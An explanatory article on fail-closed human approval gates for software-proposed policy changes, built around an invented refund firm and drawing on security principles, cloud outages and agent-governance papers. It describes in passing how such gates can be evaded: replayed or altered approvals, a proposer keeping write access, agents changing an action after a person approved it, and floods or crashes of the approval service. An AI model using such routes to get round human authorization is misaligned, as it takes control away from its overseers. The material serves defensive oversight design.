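# Fail-Closed Human Authorization Gates for Automated Policy Changes

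## Automated policy changes and the gate that stops them

A fail-closed human authorization gate is a control on software that can rewrite its own operating rules. The software may draft a change to a permission limit, a risk threshold or a monitoring setting, but the change takes effect only after someone with the authority to do so approves it. If no valid authorization arrives, the gate refuses the change and the old rule stays in force. Such gates are part of the older practice of change management, in which organizations review changes to important systems before making them. They differ from earlier controls in that a program, often a large language model in some recent systems, drafts the new rule and could also put it into effect.

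### Terms, and an invented example

"Policy" has a narrower meaning here than in politics or management. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for AI agents (programs in which a language model acts through software tools), defines a policy as a rule or set of rules that a machine can evaluate to determine, among other things, eligibility, constraints and approvals. A computer applies the policy at the moment of action, and the same input under the same version always gives the same answer. A line of configuration that caps refunds at $200 is a policy in this sense, but a staff handbook is not.

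*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that customer-support agents already issue refunds, so a refund desk is a realistic running example. The firm and all its figures are invented. Its AI agents may refund up to $200 without human approval, and larger requests go to staff. A separate program reads complaints, logs and incident reports and drafts 100 rule changes a week. Of these, 70 only tighten the policy by removing things it allows, such as refunds to gift cards. The other 30 loosen the policy by allowing something it previously forbade, and some of them also tighten it, such as a draft that lowers the limit for new accounts and raises it for old ones. One of the 30 would raise the limit from $200 to $500 for customers of more than a year.

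| Term | Meaning | In the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A machine-enforced rule or setting that determines what a system may do | Agents may refund up to $200 without a person |
| Automated policy change | A change to a policy that software, not a person, proposes and could also put into force | The draft that raises the limit to $500 |
| Proposer | The software that drafts a policy change from evidence | The program that reads complaints, logs and incident reports |
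| Gate | The component that decides whether a proposed change takes effect | A service between the proposer and the live refund rules |
| Reviewer | The person entitled to authorize or refuse a change | The head of refunds |
| Authorization | A recorded decision by an entitled person that lets one exact change take effect | Her signed approval of "$500, customers of more than a year" |
| Impact threshold | The configurable level of estimated impact above which a change needs human authorization | A cap on the extra money a change could release in a week |
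| Last approved policy | The policy that stays in force while a change is pending or after a refusal | The $200 limit |

The signature authorizes only one exact change. If the proposer edits its draft to $600 or drops the one-year condition after the head of refunds has signed, her signature no longer covers it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists whether a modified action requires renewed approval among the things to test in any human gate.

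A gate that fails closed refuses a change when authorization is missing or any check cannot be completed, while one that fails open lets the change through. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists "failing open" as another name for a design that, on an error, falls back to a less secure state than others available to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a mundane case from one project, in which a hook, a small script that runs automatically before an action, stopped enforcing its gate because a program it depended on was missing.

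Suppose the firm's approval service crashes on a Friday night while the $500 draft is still pending. If the gate fails open, the agents start paying $500 refunds on Saturday. A fail-closed gate keeps the limit at $200, and the head of refunds can review the draft on Monday. The gate has to block the change because a missing answer is not evidence that anyone approved it.

### Gates on actions and gates on rule changes

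Many organizations already require a person to approve an agent's more consequential actions, such as paying a refund. A gate on rule changes requires a person to approve changes such as a higher refund limit. That decision has a wider effect than approving a single refund because it applies to every payment the new limit will cover.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies both controls to a single payments agent. The policy gates the agent's actions by forbidding high-value payments unless the agent presents an approval credential from the treasury. It also treats raising the high-value threshold as a policy change that requires a new authorization. The payments case is an illustration for a prototype, and the paper lists as an open problem a formal protocol for such delegated changes, in which a higher authority would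 have to approve the increase.

A gate on actions cannot catch a wrong rule, because it checks each action against that rule. Once the limit rises from $200 to $500, a $450 refund to a long-standing customer no longer reaches a person. Suppose customers of more than a year make 400 refund requests of between $200 and $500 each week. An employee who wrongly approves one of them costs the firm at most $500. If the new limit is the mistake, say because fraudsters have learned to buy old accounts, the agents can pay 4,000 such requests in ten weeks, for up to $2 million, and every payment will look compliant in the log. Restoring the $200 limit at that point stops further automatic payments but does not recover the money already paid.

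Rule changes also take effect quickly. In the model set out in Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a policy change needs no redeployment and immediately alters what every agent in its scope may do. Raising a ceiling in that model requires two human signatures beforehand. The book is conceptual and contains no measurements, but a Google outage in June 2025, which involved no AI, provides a measured case of how fast a policy change can spread. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), new code for checking usage quotas had been rolled out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a policy change could trigger it. On June 12, a policy change containing blank fields replicated worldwide within seconds and sent the service into a crash loop. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* names OpenAI,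 Shopify and MailChimp among the companies affected. The change broke a service but granted no wrongful permission, so the case is evidence only of how far a single rule change can reach and how little time there is to stop it.

Wrong permissions tend to be less noticeable. In *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, Saxena draws on conversations with banks and payment networks to describe payment agents that began as decision support. Staff relaxed the confirmation requirements because the system was reliable, then raised the autonomy thresholds because the business case was clear, then connected new services. Each step was reasonable, but together they gave the system high-risk authority under governance designed for a cautious pilot. Saxena writes that "no one made the decision at all." The account names no institutions and gives no counts. It describes staff changing the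 rules themselves, and an automated proposer that drafts 30 changes a week that loosen policy could produce the same result much sooner.

Approving actions one by one would not have exposed that drift. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that human approval determines whether a specific action is acceptable when it is proposed, but not whether the path leading to it already contains a violation.

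### Why organizations want rules that update themselves

Adaptive governance continually revises its rules in response to evidence. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes it as future work and compares it to the way organizations update their policies from operational experience, except that the revisions would be automatic and based on the agents' own reasoning records.

Automating policy changes is appealing because hand-written rules keep up poorly with change. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that safety requirements are rarely complete before deployment, since new uses, changing user behavior and unfamiliar attacks expose gaps later. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem the "static agent dilemma", in which the agent's behavior is fixed at deployment while the business around it keeps changing.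 It also describes the usual repair process, in which an expert notices an error and explains it informally to an engineer, who interprets the explanation, edits the code or the prompt and redeploys. The expert then checks the result. Every handover takes time and can lose part of the meaning.

New attacks and changes in the law add to the pressure to update policies. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes a software layer that would recommend these updates. It would search enforcement logs for new attack patterns, find rules that raise too many false alarms or that people routinely bypass, and flag gaps when the law changes in any of several jurisdictions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), written for regulated finance, also calls for incidents and near misses to inform policy, but requires evidence, the owner's approval, regression checks (tests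 that the change has not broken what worked before) and a plan for reversing the update before it is accepted.

Frequent change makes a system more adaptable but less predictable and harder to audit, a tradeoff described in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026). In the refund firm, the agents might turn down a $300 request on Monday and pay an identical one on Thursday, and both decisions would be correct if the rule changed in between. To confirm that, an auditor would need to know which version of the rule was in force on each day and who had authorized it.

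### Systems that already draft their own rules

VEPA, from researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, changes rules without human approval. It maintains a guardrail, a layer that allows or refuses an agent's action before the action runs. Each rule pairs a condition with a decision, such as refusing when the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organization. After each round of activity, the system receives labels giving the correct decision for some cases. A language model uses the failures to draft patches that add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules, with at most 30 candidates per update. A conventional program then discards any candidate that is malformed or in which two rules give opposite decisions for the same event.

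A rule that survives still needs evidence before it takes effect. Nguyen and colleagues begin by assuming that every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* supporting and *c* contradicting cases, their estimate of the rule's error rate follows a Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *s*) distribution. By default, the rule takes effect once the median of that distribution is at most 5%. This requires 13 supporting cases with no contradictions, about 32 with one, and about 51 with two. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule.

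A rule that has just qualified on 13 clean cases still has a 49% chance (0.95 to the power of 14) of a true error rate above 5%, on the model's assumptions. By default, rules that allow and rules that refuse need the same amount of evidence, but an operator can require more for rules that allow. In the refund firm, 13 refunds that staff had marked as correct could put a matching "allow" rule into force, even though nobody had considered the rule itself.

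VEPA works well at keeping rules accurate in tests on recorded agent behavior. On a stream that mixed three safety and security benchmarks, it ended with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, here averaged over the allow and refuse decisions) of about 0.86. Two adaptive guardrails that store their lessons as natural-language text reached 0.80 and 0.78. Removing VEPA's automatic verifier lowered its score by 0.13, and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. These scores don't reflect how serious each wrong decision is, so they cannot show whether 13 cases are enough for a rule that releases money.

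Google Cloud's Agent Gym also has software draft the rules, but no rule applies without explicit human approval. An expert reviews a case and describes the error in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a candidate correction rule. Ordinary code, which the model cannot bypass, checks that the rule is well formed, that it matches the reviewed case, and that it does not match other cases in a sample. If it does match others, the model narrows the rule, for up to three cycles, and the system then shows the expert any remaining unintended matches with a warning. The system records who approved each rule, when, and for which cases.

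Some of these corrections effectively loosen the policy, since one type of rule resumes processing a document that the agent rejected too early. Several stakeholders must approve changes to the core "constitution", the rule book and data specification on which everything else depends. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues offer as evidence a working implementation for invoices, which shows that such a gate can be built, but they do not report how often an expert approves a bad rule.

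Commercial software takes a similar approach. Microsoft sells an agent that checks every 24 hours for users and applications that a company's access policies don't cover, and suggests changes such as requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in. It changes an existing policy only when an administrator explicitly approves. It creates new policies in report-only mode, which logs what a policy would have done without enforcing it.

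*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a system for running AI agents that falls between VEPA, which activates changes automatically, and Agent Gym, which requires approval of every rule. Antahkarana applies its own tightening changes automatically and leaves every loosening change for a person to merge. Under this approach, the refund firm's 70 tightening drafts would take effect each week without a person's approval, and the other 30, including the $500 limit, would wait for the head of refunds.

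## Why missing authorization means refusal

A draft policy change that needs approval from the head of refunds may never get an answer. She may be ill, the request may land in a spam folder, or the approval service may be down. The gate needs a default for those cases. The argument for making it refusal comes from computer security and is much older than software that drafts its own rules.

### The argument from 1975

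In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protecting stored information. They credit one of these, "fail-safe defaults", to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. A system that follows this principle denies access by default and lists the conditions for granting it, instead of granting access by default and listing the conditions for refusing it. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles*, written for a university course on computer security.

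Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. The first is that designers of a large system will think too little about some parts of it, and it is safer if those parts stay inaccessible. The second is that the mechanism itself may contain mistakes. If it works by granting permission, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access instead, which "may go unnoticed in normal use" because ordinary users rarely try routes they should not have.

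Suppose a bug makes the refund firm's gate misread signatures. If the gate rejects valid ones, the head of refunds sees that the limit is still $200 after she approved a $500 limit, and she asks why. If the gate accepts unsigned drafts, everything appears to work, and a customer who receives $500 has no reason to complain.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew the principle from experience and offered no measurements. Saltzer had already published a version of it in a paper on the Multics operating system, which noted that the project's principles emerged during the work, not in advance. The case for default refusal therefore rests on reasoning, which assumes that people will notice a mistaken refusal because somebody wanted what was refused. A policy gate may not meet that condition. The proposer is software and will not complain, and customers do not know that a higher limit was pending. A gate can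 wrongly refuse a good draft for months unless it reports every refused or waiting draft to a person responsible for the outcome.

### Silence and the burden of asking

A reviewer who has not replied may approve of the draft, oppose it, or not have seen it. Her silence should raise confidence in a draft only if she is more likely to stay silent about drafts she would approve than about drafts she would refuse. When the approval service has crashed, she is silent about every draft, so her silence is not evidence for or against any of them.

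A firm could try to make silence informative by telling the reviewer that any draft she does not oppose within 48 hours takes effect. Suppose that 5% of drafts are bad and that she opens half of all drafts in time. She objects to nine in ten of the bad drafts she opens and never objects to a good one. Her silence is then some evidence that a draft is good, since the share of bad drafts among those that take effect falls from 5% to about 2.8%. But 55% of the bad drafts still take effect, because she never opened half of them and missed a tenth of the rest. If her habits stay the same but the gate refuses by default, only 5% of the bad drafts take effect, though half of the good drafts are still waiting after 48 hours.

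Default refusal also makes the team that runs the proposer responsible for supplying the evidence and obtaining an answer. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder, who wanted designers to argue why something should be accessible rather than why it should be closed. If permission were the default, the head of refunds would have to find the bad drafts among 30 every week before a deadline, and if she took a two-week holiday, 60 loosening changes would take effect without anyone's consent. An attacker who could not forge her signature could also get changes through by crashing the approval service or sending her more drafts than she could review.

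### How legislatures treat their own silence

Legislatures face a similar choice when they let ministers or agencies write detailed rules. The UK Parliament uses both defaults for statutory instruments, the rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Under the affirmative procedure, an instrument needs a vote of approval, normally from both Houses. Under the negative procedure, it becomes or remains law unless either House votes against it, normally within 40 days. The House of Commons annulled no instrument between 1980 and 2024, which suggests that legislatures rarely use a veto when doing nothing counts as consent. However, ministers sometimes withdraw an instrument that faces opposition.

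The Congressional Review Act of 1996, the general US law on congressional review of agency rules, treats silence as consent. Agencies send their new rules to Congress, and a rule stands unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. Congress regularly receives rules this way, including a Federal Communications Commission rule on foreign control of communications networks that the Congressional Record lists as received on April 9, 2026. *Scalise's End of Year Recap*, from the office of the Republican House majority leader, counts 22 resolutions of disapproval signed into law in 2025, the most under any Congress. It describes them as undoing Biden administration regulations, so Congress used its veto heavily only after control of the government had changed hands.

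The proposed REINS Act would reverse the default for the largest rules. Ballotpedia's *REINS Act* explains that Congress can now nullify a rule after it takes effect, but under the proposal it would have to approve a major rule first. The U.S. Senate's *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025* (2025) sets the main threshold at an annual effect on the economy of $100 million. A rule would also count as major if it sharply raised costs or prices, or significantly harmed areas such as competition or employment. If Congress did not enact a resolution of approval within 70 working days of its session, the rule would not take effect, and neither chamber could take up another such resolution for it in the same Congress. Nonmajor rules would still take effect unless Congress objected, so the bill works like an authorization gate that applies only above an impact threshold.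 The bill also forbids amendments to the resolution, so Congress would have to accept or reject the exact rule the agency submitted.

The REINS Act is not law. According to Ballotpedia's *Administrative state 2025 legislation* (2025), versions of it have passed the House but never the Senate, and legislators removed similar provisions from the 2025 budget law before the House passed it. Modern Action, a bill-tracking site, still listed the House version as in committee in August 2026. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

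In *Letter Opposing REINS in Reconciliation* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center and dozens of other groups object to the default itself, arguing that inaction could block even uncontroversial rules, "for any reason or no reason at all". The bill's sponsors tried to prevent that. A resolution would leave committee automatically after 15 working days, and a chamber that had not voted by the last day of the period would have to vote then. But the bill also recognizes each chamber's constitutional right to change its own procedures, so a vote is not guaranteed, and either chamber could still vote no.

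The groups also point out that the US workplace safety agency has been working since 2016 on a standard to protect health care and social assistance workers from violence, and that the rate of serious injuries has risen in the meantime. The example illustrates that people can get hurt while old rules stay in place. But that delay happened without the REINS Act, so it isn't evidence of how much delay a vote in Congress would add.

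Another clause exempts deregulatory actions from the votes in Congress. The sponsors see new restrictions as the danger and hold those for approval, while the refund firm is concerned about new permissions. Refusing by default protects only against the kind of change that the designers chose to hold.

### When the old rule is the danger

Unlike Saltzer and Schroeder's default, which leaves a user with no access, a policy gate's default leaves the last approved policy running. That policy may allow a great deal, so refusing a change is only as safe as the policy already in force.

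Suppose a fraud ring discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday that the refund agents repeatedly accept the same photograph of a damaged parcel. The ring collects ten $190 refunds an hour, each below the $200 limit. Within minutes the proposer detects the pattern and drafts a change that would send staff every request supported by a photograph, but the head of refunds is away until 9 a.m. on Monday. If the gate holds every change until a person answers, the old rule stays in force for 63 hours and the firm loses $119,700, even though the gate has worked as designed.

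A designer can compare the two defaults with five estimates:

- *p*, the probability that the draft is wrong
- *h*, the harm per hour that a wrong draft would do once in force
- *d*, the hours until someone notices and reverses it
- *k*, the harm per hour of keeping the old rule if the draft is right
- *w*, the hours until the reviewer answers

Applying the draft without an answer costs *p* × *h* × *d* on average, and holding it costs (1 − *p*) × *k* × *w*. Refusal is the better default when

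*p* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *k* × *w*.

If the photograph draft has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an error would waste $100 an hour in staff time and delays until Monday, applying it at once has an expected cost of $315, while holding it costs about $113,700. For the draft that raises the limit to $500, holding is less expensive. An error there could lose the firm up to $2 million over the ten weeks before anyone notices, so with the same 5% chance, applying the draft has an expected cost of up to $100,000. If it is held for a week, staff must handle 400 requests by hand at $10 each, for an expected cost of $3,800.

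In these terms, Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mistakes concerns *d*. A mistaken permission can go unnoticed for weeks, while a mistaken restriction annoys someone the same day. This supports Antahkarana's arrangement, in which tightening changes apply automatically and loosening changes wait for a person. Using the formula still takes judgment, because *p* is hardest to estimate for a proposer with no record. A tightening change can also do serious damage. For example, a draft that refused all refunds would only remove permissions, but it would shut the desk.

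Sometimes the old rule is dangerous because it forbids too much. Suppose the firm sold a heater that its maker has recalled as a fire risk, and the last approved policy pays refunds only after the product comes back. Customers who cannot easily ship a heater may keep using it. A draft that pays them without a return is a loosening change and would also attract fraud, so it should still go to a person. An emergency override is meant for such cases. It lets a named person put a change into force before normal review, and its use is logged. Similarly, the REINS bill would let the president put a major rule into effect for 90 days in an emergency.

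An approved policy can also go out of date while nobody proposes a change. Under the REINS bill, agencies would submit at least a tenth of their existing major rules to Congress each year, and any that Congress had not approved after ten years would lapse. Without approval, the existing rule would no longer be there to fall back on. A firm that copied this idea would have to specify what replaces an expired policy. If the $200 cap expired and nothing replaced it, one system might treat the gap as "no refunds" and another as "no limit". For permissions, Saltzer and Schroeder's default of no access resolves this ambiguity, and it also suits a new agent that has no approved policy yet.

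### A refused change and a stopped service

The refund firm also has an enforcement component, the program that applies the current policy to each refund request. Engineers describe both the gate and this component as failing closed, but their refusals have very different effects. If the gate refuses a change, the agents keep paying refunds under the old limit, whereas refunds stop if the enforcement component refuses because it cannot complete a check.

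Google's June 2025 outage began in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full. New quota code crashed on blank fields in the policy data. The code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, which lets engineers turn on new code gradually. While Service Control was down, customers' requests returned errors. Nobody had chosen to refuse requests when policy data was bad, but the crash had that effect because every request had to pass through Service Control.

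Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they finished rolling out a prepared "red button" that switched off the faulty check. Some larger regions took longer to recover because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database holding the policies. The us-central1 region needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first public notice.

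It is unclear whether software or a person made the change. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* quotes Google's preliminary statement, which attributed the outage to an "invalid automated quota update". Google dropped the word "automated" from its full report and did not identify who or what had written the change, though it froze manual policy pushes afterward. The case therefore cannot show whether a human reviewer would have prevented the outage. A reviewer who saw only a summary of the change could easily have missed the blank fields.

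The change process let bad data through, and the enforcement component then stopped the service. Google promised changes to both. It would roll out policy data in stages, with enough time to validate it and detect problems, and it would split Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails.

Google did not explain why failing open was right here, but the consequences suggest the reason. A quota keeps customers from using more than their share of a service. If the quota check disappears for 40 minutes, some customers may use too much, but engineers can measure the excess and restore the limit. If the failed check blocks every request, all customers lose the service at once. A failed authorization check that let everyone in, however, could expose customers' data, and nobody can undo that. Splitting the component lets engineers choose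 a separate default for each check. Google's report does not specify which checks will fail open.

Failing open can also disrupt service, as another Google incident showed five weeks later. *Google Cloud MAJOR* reproduces Google's account of July 18, 2025, when a control device lost its connection to part of the network. The network failed open as designed and at first carried traffic without affecting customers. But 44 minutes after the first alert, a change in the network's layout sent traffic along poor routes, causing congestion, lost data and delays. Engineers had to move services away. Failing open had given them time to work on the repair, but only until network conditions changed.

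Enforcement components can often avoid choosing between stopping and letting everything through by saving a copy of the last approved policy. The component tests new policy data before replacing the copy, and if the data fails, it keeps using the copy and raises an alarm. Engineers call this failing static. If Service Control had worked this way on June 12, it would probably have kept applying the previous quotas while someone repaired the blank fields. The copy has to survive restarts so that it is still available after a crash.

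### Choosing the default at each layer

For each layer, the designer should work out what stays in force when it fails, then choose the failure that does less harm before someone notices and repairs it. The choice can differ even within one mechanism. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which always keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency.

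| Layer and failure | Default | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: a loosening change has no valid authorization | Refuse the change | The last approved policy |
| Gate: a tightening change has no answer yet | Apply it only within limits that a person set in advance; otherwise refuse | The tighter rule, or the last approved policy |
| Distribution: a new policy causes errors in the first region | Stop the rollout and restore the old version there | The last approved policy in every region |
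| Enforcement: the new policy data is unreadable | Keep the saved copy and raise an alarm | The last approved policy |
| Enforcement: no usable policy exists, and the check protects money, private data or access | Refuse the action | No automatic actions of that kind; staff take over |
| Enforcement: no usable policy exists, and the check only shares out capacity | Allow the action for a limited time and raise an alarm | The service, without its quota |

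The refund agents' spending limit protects money, so if the enforcement component loses both the current policy and its saved copy, the agents should stop issuing refunds and send every request to staff. Honest customers will complain about the delay within hours, but the firm may never recover the money from a wrong payment. A check that both protects money and allocates capacity should also refuse requests when its policy is missing, until engineers split it into two checks.

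## What happens to a proposed change, step by step

A gate needs a fixed route for every draft and a defined result wherever something can go wrong. In the refund firm, the draft that raises the limit to $500 passes through five states. It is *proposed* when it reaches the gate, *checked* once it passes every automatic test, *pending* while the head of refunds considers it, *authorized* once she signs it, and *applied* when it becomes part of the live policy. A draft ends as *refused* if it fails a test or she turns it down, and as *expired* if it runs out of time. In either case, the last approved policy stays in force.

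### The gate as a state machine

Engineers call this design a state machine. The program keeps each draft in exactly one state and lists the conditions for moving it to another. A draft can move to "applied" only from "authorized", so it cannot skip authorization.

```
submit(draft):
    change = frozen copy of the draft; state = PROPOSED
    run every check on the change
    if any result is not PASS: state = REFUSED; stop
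                              # an error, a timeout or a blank is not PASS
    state = CHECKED
    if the change needs a person:
        state = PENDING; notify the reviewers; start the deadline
    else:                     # below the threshold or in a pre-authorized range
        state = AUTHORIZED; apply(change)

answer(change, reply):
    if state is not PENDING, or the sender is not an entitled reviewer: ignore
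    if the reply is a refusal: state = REFUSED; stop
    if the reply is a valid signature on hash(change): record it
    if there are enough signatures: state = AUTHORIZED; apply(change)

deadline passes while state is PENDING: state = EXPIRED

apply(change):
    in one transaction:
        if the authorization is out of date: state = EXPIRED; stop
        if its hash does not match the change, or it is marked as used,
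           or the live rule differs from the one the change was to replace,
           or any check does not return PASS: state = REFUSED; stop
        write the audit record; mark the authorization as used
        put the change into the live policy; state = APPLIED
    if the transaction fails: undo all of it
```

A transaction is a group of database writes that either all take effect or all fail. Without one, a crash halfway through `apply` could leave a $500 limit in force with no record of who approved it.

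The states protect the policy only if nothing except the gate can write to it. The proposer should be able to read the live policy and submit drafts, but only the gate should hold the credential for changing it. If the proposer kept write access from an early trial, a bug or an attacker could bypass the gate and set the limit to $500 directly. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply a similar test to approvals of agents' actions. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce it, and only if it commits to exactly the action that runs. They therefore put their gateway on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

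The gate's own settings need the same protection, because a proposer that could add itself to the list of reviewers could approve its own drafts. AWS's Multi-party approval service, for example, holds sensitive operations until enough members of a team agree. Once a team is active, any change to it also needs the team's approval.

Suppose the $500 draft arrives at 10:00 on a Wednesday. The gate stores a copy and records that it would replace version 7 of the refund-limit rule. The automatic checks confirm that the draft came from the firm's proposer, that every required field has a value and that the new rule does not contradict any existing rule. They also estimate that the change could release up to $200,000 a week, from 400 requests of up to $500 each. That exceeds the firm's impact threshold, so at 10:01 the draft becomes pending, with a seven-day deadline.

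The head of refunds signs it at 15:00 on Thursday, which gives the gate an authorization valid for one hour. The gate repeats its checks, writes the audit record, marks the authorization as used and replaces version 7 with version 8. The agents can pay a $450 refund without asking anyone only after these steps finish, which takes a few seconds. If she had not answered by 10:00 the following Wednesday, the draft would have expired, and the proposer would have had to submit a new one based on current evidence.

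"Authorized" and "applied" are separate states because an approved change can still fail to take effect. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* likewise distinguishes between approving a request and running the operation, which can fail even after approval. If the log recorded only her signature, a reader would think the limit was $500 even if the database had rejected the write.

### What each failure should lead to

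| Failure | Required result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No reply from the reviewer | The change stays pending, then expires | Remind her, then alert the person responsible for the outcome |
| Expired request | The gate ignores any later signature | The proposer may submit a new draft, which starts from the beginning |
| Approval service unreachable | The change stays pending and the deadline keeps running | Raise an alarm; use the emergency override if waiting is dangerous |
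| Missing impact score | Refuse | Repair the scoring step and resubmit |
| Malformed change | Refuse before asking a reviewer | Return the error to the team that runs the proposer |
| Too few signatures | The change stays pending, then expires | Ask the remaining reviewers |
| Audit log unavailable | Do not apply the change | Raise an alarm; retry until the authorization expires |

AWS's approval service follows the table's rules for silence and missing signatures. Its documentation states that "Non-responses count as rejections." If a team of five needs three approvals, the operation runs as soon as the third arrives. If only two members approve and the other three don't respond, the operation doesn't run.

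Deadlines for requests vary widely. According to AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval*, a request to delete an approval team lapses after 24 hours, and the team stays active unless its members approve the deletion. Fireblocks, which provides digital-asset software, gives a group of administrators seven days to approve a request but gives a workspace owner only 48 hours to grant someone signing privileges, according to its *Approval and signing notification expiration*. Neither company explains its choice. A short deadline means reviewers decide on more recent evidence, but more good drafts lapse while a reviewer is away.

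An approval service can also fail by returning a wrong answer. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a similar failure during an outage in October 2025. Engineers had designed AWS's customer support site to bypass an account-data system whenever that system's responses were unsuccessful. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A policy gate does not need to predict every kind of bad answer if it accepts only a valid signature from an authorized reviewer and treats everything else as no answer.

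A missing impact score is dangerous because software often reads a blank number as zero. The gate would then place the change below every threshold and apply it without human review. Some designers may prefer to mark such drafts "impact unknown" and send them to a reviewer, which is also safe as long as the gate treats the impact as high. The malformed-change check needs to do more than confirm that a file opens. Google concluded in its incident report on its June 2025 outage, quoted by ITPro, that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, where software is tested before release. A policy gate can test for faults in a similar way by loading each draft into a test copy of the enforcement component before requesting a review.

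The gate refuses changes when the log is down because otherwise an attacker could hide a change by breaking the log first. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* describes how Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, likewise does not respond to requests when none of its enabled logs can record them. HashiCorp also warns that some log writes never finish, so the gate needs a time limit after which it counts a write as failed.

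The log has to cover the approval as well as the change. TYPO3's *ADR-132*, a design record from an open-source software project, describes an AI tool that already stopped with an error if it could not record a change it had made, but did not do the same if it could not record the human decision authorizing that change.

### What the signature covers

The head of refunds signs a hash, a short code computed from the full text of the change. Altering a single character, such as the 5 in $500, produces a different hash, so the gate can detect that her signature does not cover the new text. Reordering the fields would also alter the hash without altering the rule's meaning, so the gate converts every change to one standard form before hashing it. In the system built by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway then executes only its stored copy of the approved action, whatever the agent sends afterward.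 The gateway also builds the reviewer's screen from that copy, so the agent's description cannot replace the action's actual details.

European payment rules have a similar requirement. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that a payer enters must be tied to the amount and the recipient, the payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Software for AI agents often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and could measure the link between approval and action in eight. In four of those, the action could still change after a person had approved it.

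Tsipursky gives a hypothetical example in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*. An employee confirms her identity with a face scan and approves a machinery purchase. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. The face scan still proves who she is, but she never approved the revised order.

A hash alone cannot stop someone from using the same approval twice. Suppose the firm raises the limit to $500 in November, discovers fraud and returns to $200 in January. Anyone who kept the signed November change could submit it again in February, and both the text and the signature would match. Each authorization therefore needs a nonce, a unique number that the gate accepts only once. The gate must also keep a single list of used nonces. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) points out that two regional databases with separate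 lists could each accept a copy of the same approval.

An authorization also needs an expiry time because it is based on what the reviewer knew when she signed. If a database fault then delays the $500 change for three weeks, she may have seen new fraud reports and no longer want it. This limit is separate from her deadline to reply. She may need days to consider a draft, but the gate needs only minutes to apply it once she has signed. Tsipursky suggests five minutes as an example for a narrowly defined action.

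*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a proposed internet specification that is not an adopted standard, has the approver sign the hash of the action, a reference to the policy, a one-time nonce and the period during which the approval is valid. For a policy change, the approver should also sign the version of the rule being replaced, because the live policy can change while the draft awaits approval.

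### Why the gate checks again before applying

AWS's October 2025 outage began when software acted on a check result that had gone out of date. The failure was in the automation that maintains DNS records, which translate a service's name into the addresses of its machines. One program regularly wrote new plans for the records of DynamoDB, a database service. Three copies of a second program, each in a separate group of data centers, applied the plans. Before starting to apply a plan, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force.

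On the night of October 19, one copy was unusually delayed after passing that check. While it was stuck, another copy applied a much newer plan everywhere. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main address in the region. At about the same time, the faster copy started a routine clean-up that deleted plans many generations out of date, including the old plan that had just gone live. Every address for the service in that region disappeared, and the damaged state prevented the automation from applying any later plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

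AWS restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but related failures in other services continued into the following afternoon. The software had used a transaction for each overwrite, which kept each record consistent. But it checked for a newer plan before those transactions, so the result could be out of date by the time they ran. If each transaction had compared the two plans again, it would have rejected the old one. A policy gate should also never let a clean-up job delete the policy in force, however old it is.

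The check went stale even though no person had to approve those plans, and waiting for human approval leaves far more time for that to happen. The $500 draft waits 29 hours for a signature, and the firm applies about 70 tightening changes a week, so roughly a dozen will take effect in the meantime. If the draft is a complete copy of Wednesday's policy with one number changed, applying it on Thursday will silently undo all of them, including perhaps a new block on a fraud ring.

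It is better to store the draft as an edit to one named rule. If the gate instead refused any draft written against an older version of the policy, at this pace it would refuse almost every draft that waits for a person. When the head of refunds signs, the gate confirms that the named rule is still at version 7 and repeats every check against the whole current policy. If a change to another rule has raised the estimated impact above the figure she saw, the gate returns the draft to her for a new signature.

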